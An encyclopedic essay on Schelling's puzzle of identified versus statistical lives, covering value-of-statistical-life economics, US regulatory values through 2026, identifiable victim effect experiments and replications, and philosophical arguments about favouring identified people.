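# Identified versus Statistical Lives: Schelling's Puzzle about Valuing Unknown Victims

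## Schelling's 1968 essay on the value of reducing risk

People often give more to save one person they know is in danger than to lower a risk that will kill several people nobody can name in advance. The American economist Thomas Schelling described this contrast with two cases in *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968). In the first, a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will "prolong her life until Christmas", and small donations swamp the post office. In the second, the public learns that without a sales tax the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and slightly more patients will die preventable deaths, and "not many will drop a tear or reach for their checkbooks". The essay appeared in *Problems in Public Expenditure Analysis*, a Brookings Institution volume, and its main subject was how a government should value spending that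 makes death a little less likely.

The girl is an identified life, a particular person known to be in danger when the decision is made. The hospital patients are statistical lives. A statistical life is one expected death in a group whose members each face a risk, when nobody knows who will die. If 10,000 patients each face an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death, one statistical life is at stake, although two or three of them might die, or none. Psychologists call the tendency to help identified victims more than statistical ones the identifiable victim effect.

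The girl differs from the patients in four ways that usually occur together. First, donors know who she is. Second, they know details about her, and such details can move people even when they describe no real person, as when a charity invents a typical child for a poster. Third, she is certain to die soon without the operation, while almost any given patient will survive a worse hospital. Fourth, the risk is concentrated on her instead of spread thinly across a state's population.

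These differences need not occur together. Suppose a faulty batch of pills will kill exactly one of the thousand patients who took it. A death is certain, but nobody knows who will die. If a test then identifies patient 412 as the victim, everyone knows which patient will die but nothing else about them. A person with an undiscovered heart defect faces a concentrated risk that nobody has noticed, and a named firefighter about to enter a building may have a nine in ten chance of surviving. Experimenters later tried to vary the differences one at a time.

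Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, link several differences between the girl in Schelling's example and statistical victims to separate causes. Details about the girl make people picture someone suffering. Certainty matters because people value cutting a risk from 0.1 to zero more than an equal cut from 0.3 to 0.2. Concentration matters politically because a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each stand to gain a little. Pratt and Zeckhauser also note that the puzzle is worse than most retellings suggest, because the operation would only delay the girl's death.

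### Bomber crews and the value of a pilot

*The Cold-War Origins of the Value of Statistical Life (VSL)* (Banzhaf, 2013) traces the question of how to value such risks to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. After the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force asked RAND to design a first strike. RAND's analysts compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombs and bombers to find the one that would do the most damage on a fixed budget. In 1950 they recommended sending large numbers of cheap, vulnerable propeller planes, many of them decoys. Their calculation gave no weight to the lives of the aircrews, which infuriated the Air Force's commanders, many of them former pilots.

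Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at RAND, suggested valuing an airman's life at the most equipment the Air Force would sacrifice to save him. Training a replacement might cost $10,000, he wrote, yet the Air Force might prefer to lose $15,000 of equipment if that saved the man. Schelling spent time at RAND later in the decade, and in 1963 his student Jack Carlson, a former fighter pilot, applied much the same idea to real decisions. The Air Force's manual told pilots when to eject from a plane with failing controls instead of trying to land it, a rule that saved pilots but lost aircraft. Carlson calculated that the rule implied a value of at least $270,000 for a pilot's life. An ejection capsule for the B-58 bomber, with an estimated design cost of $80 million and one to three lives saved a year, implied a minimum value between $1.17 million and $9 million.

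Carlson also looked at hazard pay. Pilots accepted an added risk of death of roughly 2 to 5 in a thousand per year for about $2,280. Dividing the pay by the risk gives $491,000 to $983,000 per life, but, as Banzhaf observes, Carlson never did the division. He thought in terms of lives when a commander made the choice, but only in terms of a risk and its price when a pilot did.

### Schelling's proposal

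In his 1968 essay, Schelling asked what it is worth to lower the frequency of death in a population, setting aside the worth of a human life and the prevention of any particular person's death. He then asked who values that reduction, and answered "the people who may die". A planner deciding on a guardrail should therefore start from what it is worth to the drivers who will pass it, and disregard the planner's own feelings about their lives.

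Many people held that economists could not put a price on death. Schelling replied that the same is true of cola and Novocain until someone sells them or asks people about them. "Where life and death are concerned we are all consumers", he wrote. He suggested looking for the answer in the price system and in surveys, and economists soon tried both. Most of the later estimates come from wages, since workers in dangerous jobs tend to demand extra pay. Surveys can cover any risk, but the amounts people state vary too little with the size of the probability.

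The main alternative at the time was to value a life by lost earnings. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* illustrates the difference with a programme that will save ten statistical lives in a population of 100,000. Schelling's approach values the programme at whatever those 100,000 people would together pay to reduce their individual risks by 1 in 10,000. The earnings approach values it at ten times the average value of a lifetime's future income. The earnings figure is easy to calculate, and engineers and government agencies used it widely, but it leaves out people's own wish to go on living. Taken literally, it also assigns no value to preventing a retired person's death.

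Later readers often think the girl's donors are making a mistake. Pratt and Zeckhauser open with the passage and argue that society overspends on concentrated risks. Others have called the neglect of statistical lives "statistical murder", a phrase that Hammitt and Treich (2007), in *Statistical vs. Identified Lives in Benefit-Cost Analysis*, trace to the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Schelling's own words are milder. He wrote that avoiding the death of a named individual "cannot be treated straightforwardly as a consumer choice", because it "involves anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion". He added that many people who know the individuals cannot even say whether one should die so that two may live.

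Hammitt and Treich cite those lines as recognition that identification may impair rational decisions. That seems to read too much into them. Schelling is setting aside a kind of case that his method does not cover, and guilt or responsibility might distort judgement or might be a good reason to act. The passage about the girl is certainly ironic, as the mention of her brown hair shows, but it contains no argument that her donors are wrong. Philosophers took up that question much later.

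### The value of a statistical life

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up for a stated benefit, here a small cut in the risk of death. The value of a statistical life is willingness to pay divided by the size of that cut. In a city of a million people, cleaner air that lowered everyone's risk of dying this year by 1 in 500,000 would prevent two deaths on average. If each resident would pay $20 for it, the city would pay $20 million in total, or $10 million for each death avoided. Dividing one resident's $20 by 1/500,000 gives the same $10 million.

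Nobody in this city has put a price of $10 million on a life, their own or anyone else's. A resident who would pay $20 to avoid a tiny risk might refuse any sum in exchange for certain death. The term "value of a statistical life" encourages the confusion, and the economist Trudy Ann Cameron has proposed dropping it and speaking of people's willingness to swap money for "microrisks". Banzhaf thinks the ambiguity once made the method easier to accept, because officials wanted a value for lives, economists could measure only values for risks, and the phrase could mean either.

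A second confusion is to compare what the residents pay for their own safety with the nickels and dimes that people mail in to save the girl. Willingness to pay for one's own safety differs from willingness to give to others, and a large gap between them would not by itself show that anybody is inconsistent. The puzzle about the girl is that the same public that sends her money will not support a tax that would save other people, so both halves of it concern giving to others.

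The value of a statistical life follows from expected utility theory, in which a person weighs how good each possible outcome would be by its probability. Let p be the risk of death over some period and w the person's wealth. Let u_a(w) be the utility of that wealth if the person is alive and u_d(w) its utility if the person is dead, which can matter because people care about what they leave behind. Expected utility is then

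EU = (1 − p) u_a(w) + p u_d(w)

Now lower p by a very small amount and take away just enough money to leave the person no better and no worse off. Per unit of risk, the safer prospect adds u_a(w) − u_d(w). Each dollar taken away costs u_a'(w) if the person lives and u_d'(w) if not, where the prime stands for the utility of one more dollar. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives the rate at which the person trades money for safety:

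V = [u_a(w) − u_d(w)] / [(1 − p) u_a'(w) + p u_d'(w)]

The numerator is what the person loses by dying, and the denominator is the expected usefulness of a dollar. On the usual assumptions, richer people have a higher V because they lose more by dying and each dollar is less useful to them.

### Why a person in grave danger may pay more

The risk p appears only in the denominator. If a dollar does less good to the dead than to the living, u_d'(w) is smaller than u_a'(w), and a higher p shifts weight towards the smaller term. The denominator then shrinks and V rises. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "dead-anyway" effect. Someone who will probably die has little reason to save money for later.

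In the simplest case, utility equals wealth if the person lives and zero if they die, which reduces the formula to V = w/(1 − p). A person with $100,000 then has a V of about $100,000 when nearly safe, $200,000 when the risk of death is one half and $1 million when it is nine in ten. These values are far too low to be realistic, but the important result is that V rises with risk. Pratt and Zeckhauser apply the same assumptions to a Russian roulette example from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A player facing four bullets in a six-chamber revolver should pay a third of their wealth to have one removed, while a player facing a single bullet should pay only a sixth, although most people's intuition is that removing the single bullet is worth more.

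A patient with a fatal disease who spends nearly everything on a slim chance of a cure may be rational. This assumes that money is worth less after the patient's death, which might not hold for a parent whose children would need the money more if the parent died.

Concentrating a risk also has an effect in the opposite direction. When a few people must pay for a large reduction in risk, they soon become poor, and each further dollar is harder to give up. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "high-payment" effect. A community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to remove a one-tenth chance of one death, but a typical individual who bore that risk alone would be unlikely to spend that much.

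Which effect is larger depends on the numbers. In one of Pratt and Zeckhauser's examples, one death is expected among a hundred people who each have 50 units of wealth. For a programme that cuts the risk by a tenth, their utility function yields a total willingness to pay of about 42 units if a single person is sure to die, and about 26 if all hundred share the risk equally. For a programme that cuts the risk by a quarter, the ranking reverses, with a total of about 48 units if one person bears all the risk and 64 if the hundred share it.

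People in grave danger will pay more per unit of risk reduction because they will probably not live to use the money otherwise. This dead-anyway effect alone does not justify a government spending more per unit of risk on them, since public money comes from everyone and most taxpayers will live to use theirs. Pratt and Zeckhauser ask what people would agree to before they knew their own wealth or level of risk, and conclude that public spending should correct for the effect. This is an ex ante standard, which judges a policy by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, whereas an ex post standard judges it by how people actually fare.

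### Identified lives in cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis compares a project's gains and losses in money and approves the project if the gains are larger. Hammitt and Treich asked whether this procedure favours identified lives. In their model, identification is a matter of degree. One lottery assigns each person a level of risk, and a second decides who dies. Lives are statistical while nobody knows the result of the first lottery, and they become identified as people learn that their risks differ widely.

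The simplest example involves two people and a profitable but dangerous project. Each has $100,000 and would be sure to survive without the project, which adds an average risk of death of 10 percent. If they know only the average, each needs $11,111 in compensation. If they learn that one of them bears a 20 percent risk and the other none, the first needs $25,000 and the second nothing, an average of $12,500. A project that pays each of them $12,000 therefore compensates them enough only if they don't know who bears the risk, although the expected number of deaths is the same either way. If the project is certain to kill one known person, no sum may be enough. The philosopher John Broome raised this problem in 1978.

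In this example, then, knowing who would be harmed protects those people, but knowing who would be rescued can work against them. Suppose both people have an 80 percent chance of survival and a safety measure would add ten percentage points on average. If neither knows who will benefit, each would pay $11,111. If they know which of them will get the whole benefit, that person will pay $20,000 to raise their chance of survival from 80 to 100 percent, and the other will pay nothing. Total willingness to pay falls from $22,222 to $20,000, so the identified beneficiary gets less weight in the analysis, the opposite of the identifiable victim effect.

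The dead-anyway effect can reverse this when the beneficiaries also face a higher initial risk than everyone else. Suppose 50 people will die and a programme can save 20 of them. Under the simple utility function, total willingness to pay equals the entire wealth of 50 people if the 50 are known, but the wealth of only about 29 if a hundred people share the risk. If people dislike financial risk, the total can rise or fall as the group shrinks. But if analysts ask such people what they would accept to go without a safety measure, instead of what they would pay to get it, knowing who benefits raises the total.

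Hammitt and Treich conclude that cost-benefit analysis has no systematic bias towards identified lives, so something else must explain the public's apparent preference for them. Concern for others does not automatically explain it. A pure altruist, who cares about other people's welfare as they themselves see it, welcomes a neighbour's safety but regrets what the neighbour pays for it. On balance, the altruist is pleased only if the neighbour gains overall, so this concern cannot turn a bad project into a good one. Hammitt and Treich instead suggest empathy with known individuals, legal responsibility, lobbying by small groups and politicians who play on voters' sympathies as explanations, but do not test them.

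### Official values in 2025 and 2026

American agencies now use Schelling's idea routinely. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), on a page effective from 20 March 2026, sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and the department raises it to keep up with prices and real incomes. At the current rate, reducing one person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $142. The department warned in earlier guidance that the calculation is "not the valuation of life as such".

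Other agencies have had more trouble. In 2003 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assigned a lower value to the lives of elderly people than to those of younger people because they had fewer years left, and public anger forced it to back down. On 24 February 2026 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance it had issued less than two years before and returned to its earlier method. One of its reasons was that it appeared to be inflating benefits to support the rules it wanted.

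The largest change concerns air pollution, whose victims are statistical lives almost by definition. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits, including deaths avoided, of reducing ozone and fine particles (PM2.5, those less than 2.5 micrometres across). The policy appeared in the EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on gas-burning turbines. The agency said its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026). The policy covers every proposal from the EPA's air office, according to The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026).

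The agency's administrator, Lee Zeldin, disputed that headline and said the EPA would still consider lives saved when it set pollution limits. But Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* points out that the turbine rule came with no analysis of health benefits, and Taft's *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines* notes that the formal economic analysis covered only compliance costs and savings. Uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to publish a range. The EPA instead gave a precise cost and no figure for the benefit, much as RAND did with the lives of its aircrews in 1950.

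The omission is large. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a point-by-point rebuttal from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, attributes more than half of all the benefits of federal regulation in recent decades to deaths avoided through lower ozone and fine-particle levels. Researchers outside the government still make such estimates. In November 2026, the institute's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the cost of the extra air pollution from repealing federal standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

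## Experiments on whether people favour identified victims, 1997 to 2026

In *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) reported what they believed to be the first systematic experiments on the effect. Their leading example was Jessica McClure, who fell into a well in Texas in late 1987, when she was eighteen months old. Rescuers took 58 hours to free her, television carried the rescue live, and Americans sent her family more than $700,000 over the following months.

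Jessica McClure's case alone cannot show which feature moved the donors. Viewers saw a blameless toddler and her tearful parents, she would certainly have died without help, and she was the only person in the well. The same features set Schelling's girl apart from the hospital patients, and they occurred together in both cases. People also remember McClure partly because the money came in, whereas a named child whose appeal fails rarely becomes an example in a paper. A list of famous rescues could therefore suggest a strong effect even if identifying a victim usually made no difference.

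### Testing the features one at a time

Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible causes of the preference for identified victims: vivid details about the victim, the certainty of death, the timing of the decision (before or after the danger strikes) and the proportion of the people at risk who can be saved. They illustrate the last cause with 120 people who will die in a plane crash this year. Before the crash, these people are 120 among the millions who fly, but afterwards they are 120 of the 120 on board. An identified victim is the extreme case, because that one person is the whole group at risk and will die without help.

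The first study had 127 participants, mostly students, with some visitors to a shopping mall near Boston. Of these, 86 rated the importance of each scenario from one to five, with other questions between the two scenarios in a pair. The other 41 saw both scenarios together and said which mattered more, if either did. Jenni and Loewenstein reasoned that people would endorse on reflection a preference that survived this direct comparison.

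The vividness scenario described either an injured "person" or a young secretary injured on the way to spend a weekend with her parents. In the certainty scenario, either ten contaminated yogurts would kill ten people, or an allergy would kill about ten of a thousand customers. In the proportion scenario, a road safety programme would save either all 25 people who die each year at one interchange or 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. In the timing scenario, a pesticide either had already poisoned somebody or was about to.

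| Feature | Rated the scenario with this feature higher | Rated the other scenario higher | Rated both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid details | 8 | 13 | 64 |
| Certain deaths | 26 | 6 | 54 |
| High proportion saved | 44 | 13 | 29 |
| Danger has already struck | 12 | 24 | 50 |

Proportion had the clearest effect. The effect remained when people compared the two scenarios directly, with 21 favouring saving 25 out of 25, three favouring saving 25 out of 50,000 and 17 indifferent. The preference for preventing deaths that were certain disappeared when people saw the two scenarios together. Vivid details made no significant difference. Contrary to the prediction, raters thought it more important to act before the poisoning than after it, perhaps because the field did not have to be sprayed.

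The second study, of 121 adults at Pittsburgh's airport, first checked that the effect existed. Participants imagined running a hospital and refusing to pay for an expensive measure that had a 0.1 percent chance of saving a child from lead poisoning. A child then died. Participants felt more responsible if they had refused an experimental treatment for a child already in the hospital than if they had refused to screen the whole community, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. This is a real difference between an identified and a statistical victim, but it concerns guilt after a death, which may not predict what people will spend to prevent one.

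Jenni and Loewenstein then repeated their four tests with better materials. To test vividness, they wrote a realistic news story about a man or woman trapped in a garage after an earthquake, and asked whether to close a nearby highway that carried 230,000 cars a day. Neither a description nor a photograph of the victim had a consistent effect on the answers. Certainty and timing had no significant effect. Proportion had an effect again, though a weaker one. Participants gave higher priority to a project to save two pedestrians a year when these were two of the four deaths at one junction than when they were two of 1,700 deaths across Pennsylvania. The difference was about 0.9 points on a ten-point scale and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

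On this evidence Jenni and Loewenstein suggested that the identifiable victim effect might be entirely due to proportion. One clear result and one borderline one are weak support for such a broad conclusion. As they acknowledged, a programme that ends all deaths at an interchange may sound more effective than one that removes 25 deaths from 50,000. The proportion also depends on which group is used for comparison, so the same two pedestrians can be half of one group and a tiny fraction of another.

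### Choosing a recipient without describing one

George Loewenstein himself doubted that proportion was the full explanation. Testing this was difficult because almost any way of identifying a person also reveals something about them, even if only a name, and donors may respond to that information. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by fixing who the recipient would be but revealing nothing about that person, much as a test might pick out patient 412 in the example of the faulty pills.

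In their laboratory experiment, 76 students sat in groups of about ten and each received $10 in tokens. Half then lost their tokens in a card draw. Each student who kept the money could share it with a student who had lost it, selected by drawing a number from a bag. Some students drew the number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned whose number had been drawn. Students who drew the number first gave an average of $3.42, compared with $2.12 among those who decided first. The share who gave nothing was nearly the same in both groups, but 46 percent of those who drew first gave at least half their money, compared with 19 percent of those who decided first.

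A field experiment followed with 234 people in public places around Pittsburgh, who had each just earned $5 for filling in a survey. They read a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes, describing four needy families. In one version, the charity had already chosen which family would get the next house but didn't say which. In the other, it would choose later. People gave an average of $2.93 when the family had already been chosen and $2.33 when it had not, and 70 percent gave something in the first case compared with 57 percent in the second.

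These are the cleanest tests of identification, because only the wording and the timing of a draw changed. Small and Loewenstein argue that people find it easier to imagine and sympathise with a particular person, even an unknown one, than with whoever turns out to need help. But the samples were small, and the field result only just reached statistical significance. Nobody's life was in danger either, and the students in the laboratory were helping someone who had missed out on a $10 windfall.

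### One child or eight

Schelling compared one girl with many hospital patients. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked whether identification still matters when there are several victims. They told 247 students in Jerusalem about either one sick child or eight who would die unless donors raised 1.5 million shekels (about $300,000) for a new drug. The total was the same in both cases. Some students learned nothing more, while others learned the children's ages, their ages and names, or their ages and names with a photograph.

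Students said they would give an average of 84 shekels to a single child with a name and photograph, and 47 to one they knew nothing about. For the group of eight, the average was about 44 shekels in both cases. Knowing only the single child's age lowered the average to 26 shekels, but only the version with a photograph differed significantly from no identification. In a second experiment, students reported the most distress after reading about a single identified child, and those who felt more distress offered more money.

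Kogut and Ritov's explanation is that when people form an impression of one person, they see that person as a coherent whole, take in more information and react more strongly than they do with a collection of people. This might also explain why vivid details had no effect in Jenni and Loewenstein's 1997 study, where every participant read about several victims in a row.

Real donations gave a similar result. In Kogut and Ritov's *The singularity effect of identified victims in separate and joint evaluations* (2005), 153 students who had just earned 20 shekels could give any of it to an Israeli cancer charity. They gave an average of 10.7 shekels for one identified child and 6.6 for one unidentified child, but 5.0 for eight identified children and 8.2 for eight unidentified ones. Kogut and Ritov also checked whether donors thought one family would struggle more than eight to raise the same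 sum. When they made the cost per child equal, a separate group of students still offered more for one child than for eight, although these offers were hypothetical.

In the original experiments, the preference for a single identified child appeared when separate groups of people responded to separate appeals, but not when people compared the two directly. When 62 new students could give to either one identified child or a group of seven, but not both, 43 preferred the group and 19 the single child. They gave an average of 5.3 shekels to the group and 2.3 to the child. Students who could divide their money split it fairly evenly.

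### Rokia and the statistics

The best-known demonstration featured Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) invited people to donate part of what they had just earned to hunger relief in Africa. Some read about Rokia and saw her picture, some read statistics about millions of hungry people, and some got both. The Decision Lab's summary of the experiments, *How priming affected donation amounts by 96%*, gives average donations of $2.38 for Rokia alone, $1.14 for the statistics and $1.43 for Rokia with the statistics.

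Small and colleagues took this as evidence that sympathy drives the effect and that calculation weakens it. When they told people about the effect before asking for money, people gave less to Rokia but no more to the statistical victims, so overall giving fell. In another test, people primed to rely on feeling gave nearly twice as much to Rokia as people primed to think analytically, but the priming made little difference to gifts for statistical victims.

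But the two appeals differed in much more than identification. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018) point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim* that Rokia's appeal had a picture, told a story, explained how the money would help her and concerned only a child. The statistical appeal was a list of bullet points about adults as well as children, with no picture or explanation of what a donation would do. A well-written appeal might raise more than a dull one even if donors didn't care whether a victim was identified.

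### Replications and meta-analyses

Later and larger tests have mostly failed to find the effect. Hart and colleagues first showed 924 Americans an appeal for one named mother in poverty, five named mothers, millions of mothers, or one mother together with statistics about millions. Which appeal people saw made no significant difference to their feelings, how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate, or their support for government aid. A second experiment, with 1,085 people, corrected the faults in the Rokia study by changing only the story's words for the victims, from "Rokia" to girls across Kenya. Hart and colleagues varied the picture separately. Neither the number of victims nor the picture made a significant difference. The donations were promises from a prize that people might never win, which is a weaker test than real money.

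Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) published their analysis plan before repeating parts of the 2007 Rokia study with hypothetical donations. Their paper, *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, found that identification explained essentially none of the variation in what people offered, with a confidence interval that ruled out anything above 0.3 percent. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded attempt to replicate the Rokia study and classes the attempt as a failure.

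Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, also retested the comparison of one sick child with eight. They used Kogut and Ritov's photographs and 1,835 American participants, sixteen times as many as in the original experiment. Participants offered about the same amount and reported about the same distress whether there was one child or eight, and whether or not the children had names and faces. They offered somewhat less to children described as Russian. Kogut and Ritov had let people name any sum, but in this test participants could offer at most an imaginary $5. Many chose the maximum, which may have hidden some differences.

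Pooling the studies gives a similar result. In 2016 Lee and Feeley combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identification and helping, so identification accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people helped. They thought the effect was more reliable when the victim was a single photographed child in poverty who was not to blame. Rokia fits that description, but Hart and colleagues found no effect with a similar child.

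Even the average of 0.05 is probably too high, because journals are more likely to publish positive results. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data to allow for this, the estimate fell to 0.002. They calculated that the data were about fifteen times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. The largest studies in the collection had already suggested little or no effect, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of 0.004.

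Lesner and Rasmussen, whose field experiment Hart and colleagues describe, found no difference in the response to fundraising letters about an identifiable victim and letters with statistics. In July 2026 René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam reviewed which findings about charitable giving replicate. Lake (2026) reports in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* that the claim that one named beneficiary raises more money than statistics did not replicate. A related technique, asking donors to think about helping one person before they decide how many to help, did replicate.

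The claim that a name and a photograph generally raise more money than statistics is therefore now mostly of historical interest, and so, probably, is the claim that a single identified child draws especially large donations. Small and Loewenstein's finding that it matters whether someone has already picked the recipient is harder to judge. It still rests on two experiments with 310 people in total, and Hart, Maier, Majumder and their colleagues didn't test it, because they all changed what people knew about the victims instead. The psychological explanations are also in question, since they assume a general preference for identified victims that may not exist. Distress may well lead people to give, and Majumder and colleagues also found that people who felt more distress offered more.

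Even so, people may not respond sensibly to statistical lives. Majumder's participants offered roughly $3 whether one child was dying or eight were. If the donors in Schelling's example ignore the hospital patients, it may be more because people hardly respond to the number of lives at stake than because the girl is identified.

### Do public budgets favour identified lives?

Most experiments measure small gifts by individuals, whereas Schelling wrote about public money. Jenni and Loewenstein assert that society spends far more on identified victims. Their examples include an operation to separate conjoined twins with less than a 1 percent chance of survival, and a multinational effort that spent millions to free three whales from Arctic ice. These have the same selection problem as the Jessica McClure case, because commentators chose them for being extravagant.

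The preference for identified victims might affect health spending through doctors. In 1990 Redelmeier and Tversky found that physicians were more likely to order an extra test when they considered one patient than when they considered a group of similar patients. But Kogut and Ritov note that two later studies by Michael DeKay and colleagues could not reproduce this. The preference might also affect spending through voters, but the evidence for this is mixed. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar found that Americans supported welfare more after news reports about poverty in general than after a story about one poor person, perhaps because people more readily blame the individual when they see a single case. Hart and colleagues found no difference.

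Comparisons of cost are more informative. Small and Loewenstein write that the money sent to Jessica McClure's family could have saved hundreds of children through preventive care. They give no calculation, and saving even 200 children with that money would mean spending only $3,500 per life. Prevention is seldom that cheap in a rich country. In 1995 Tammy Tengs and colleagues collected published cost estimates for 587 ways of saving lives in the United States. The median cost of saving one year of life was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances. The victims of toxic substances are nearly always statistical, so a society that accepted such measures would pay far more to save statistical lives than to treat most patients.

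The comparison is rough because medical measures include vaccines and screening as well as treatment, and the estimates cover proposals that nobody adopted. Within medicine, Joshua Cohen, Peter Neumann and Milton Weinstein compared prevention with treatment in 2008 and found a very similar spread of cost-effectiveness in both, from measures that save money to ones that cost a great deal for little benefit. If health systems consistently overpaid to rescue identified patients, treatment should look much less cost-effective than prevention, but in these figures it does not.

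Current guidance from the US Department of Transportation lets regulators justify spending up to $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is several times what the public sent Jessica McClure's family, even after adjusting for inflation, although the donations arrived after the rescue and did not pay for it. Individual rescues can be lavish, but the claim that public budgets as a whole favour identified lives has much weaker support than its frequent repetition suggests.

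## The philosophical dispute over favouring identified people, 2012 to 2026

In August 2010 a mine in northern Chile collapsed and trapped 33 men underground. Rescuers brought them all out alive 69 days later, at an estimated cost of $10 million to $20 million. Cheaper safety measures had gone unfunded. When the men tried to climb out through a ventilation shaft, they found that the owners had never installed the ladders that safety rules required.

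Cohen, Daniels and Eyal open *Identified Versus Statistical Lives* (2015) with this rescue. Their book grew out of a 2012 conference at Harvard and covers psychology, law and public health as well as ethics. They call the preference for identified victims the identified lives effect, and ask whether it is an error or a defensible moral concern. Large experiments have mostly failed to find a general preference for identified victims, but governments and hospitals still have to decide whether to favour them.

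A single case illustrates most of the disagreement. Ann will certainly die unless an official pays to save her. The same money would instead protect 2,000 other people, exactly two of whom will otherwise die. Nobody knows which two, so each of the 2,000 faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death. Ann is like the others in age, health and everything else that might matter. One more person dies if the official saves Ann than if the official protects the 2,000, so anyone who favours saving her has to explain what justifies the extra death.

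### What an informed official would do

An official who knew which two of the 2,000 people were going to die would be choosing between Ann and two other named people, and would presumably save the two. This is true for each of the 1,999,000 possible pairs. The official therefore knows what they would do with full information, and it seems odd to do something else merely because the names are missing.

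Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, defend the general principle behind this argument. If someone would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, they should rank them that way now. Their example concerns two children who are going blind. One medicine would leave both with a considerable impairment, worth 0.8 on a scale where full sight is worth 1. The other would preserve one child's sight completely and leave the other child at 0.65, with each child equally likely to keep full sight. The second medicine gives each child a better expected result, 0.825 rather than 0.8. But someone who gives extra weight to the worse-off child would choose the first medicine if they knew which child the second would leave worse off, whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that this person should also choose the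 first medicine without knowing.

They also consider the excuse that the official did the best for each person on the available evidence. Suppose each of the 2,000 people had a guardian who knew the future. Two of these guardians would plead as hard as Ann's, and the other 1,998 would have nothing to ask for. The official can work this out in advance, so the guardians' actual ignorance of the future is a poor reason to discount what two of them would say if they knew it.

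The philosopher John Taurek denied in 1977 that the number of people saved should decide such cases, so anyone who agrees with him can reject the argument from the start. A less drastic reply is that people's earlier chances are part of what happens to them. If the official protects the 2,000, Ann dies without ever having had a chance of living, whereas if the official saves Ann, the two people who die each had a 999 in 1,000 chance. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve take no position on whether fairness requires sharing out chances. They accept that if it does, an informed person would also consider how the chances were shared, and full information would then no longer settle the choice by itself.

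The argument also depends on there being exactly two deaths. If the 2,000 faced separate and independent risks, there would be about a 14 percent chance that none would die and a 27 percent chance that only one would. An informed official would then sometimes save Ann, so the principle would not settle the choice. An official who wanted to minimise expected deaths would still protect the 2,000, but that rule is more controversial than the principle of full information. Most real prevention is more like this version of the case, with separate and independent risks.

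### Ann's complaint against each of the others

Contractualism, the moral theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in 1998, holds that an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, and that different people's complaints cannot be added together. In Scanlon's example, a worker in a television transmitter room is suffering painful electric shocks, and the only way to help him is to interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer would have a complaint as strong as his, however many millions would be annoyed.

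Johann Frick extends this theory to risk. In his ex ante contractualism, the strength of a person's complaint depends on their prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Ann faces certain death, so her complaint is a thousand times as strong as that of any one of the 2,000, who each face a 1 in 1,000 risk. Their complaints do not combine, so the official has a reason of fairness to save Ann.

Frick's vaccination example shows why this view is attractive. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, describes a version in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves all of them but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 0.999 chance of complete recovery and a 0.001 chance of death. A parent thinking only of their own child could reasonably choose the second vaccine. Frick treats the programme as a million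 such choices, each justifiable to the child concerned, even though about a thousand children will die. If doctors knew beforehand which thousand children the second vaccine would fail, those children would have a decisive complaint against it, and the doctors should use the first vaccine.

But the same reasoning favours Ann no matter how large the other group becomes. If 20 million people each faced a 1 in 1,000 risk, 20,000 of them would die, but no one's complaint would be any stronger. Frick avoids this result by treating complaints as only one kind of moral reason, which a large enough difference in the number of deaths can outweigh. That is sensible, but he gives no rule for deciding how large the difference must be, so the official still cannot tell whether one extra death outweighs Ann's complaint.

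The two people who die if the official saves Ann also seem to have a grievance that the theory misses. They had almost no complaint before the event, so it is hard to see why anybody should owe them compensation afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises this problem for risky but useful practices in general. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live with. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that the ex ante view fits many intuitions about public health but doubts that it can provide a complete ethics of risk.

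### The doomed and the unlucky

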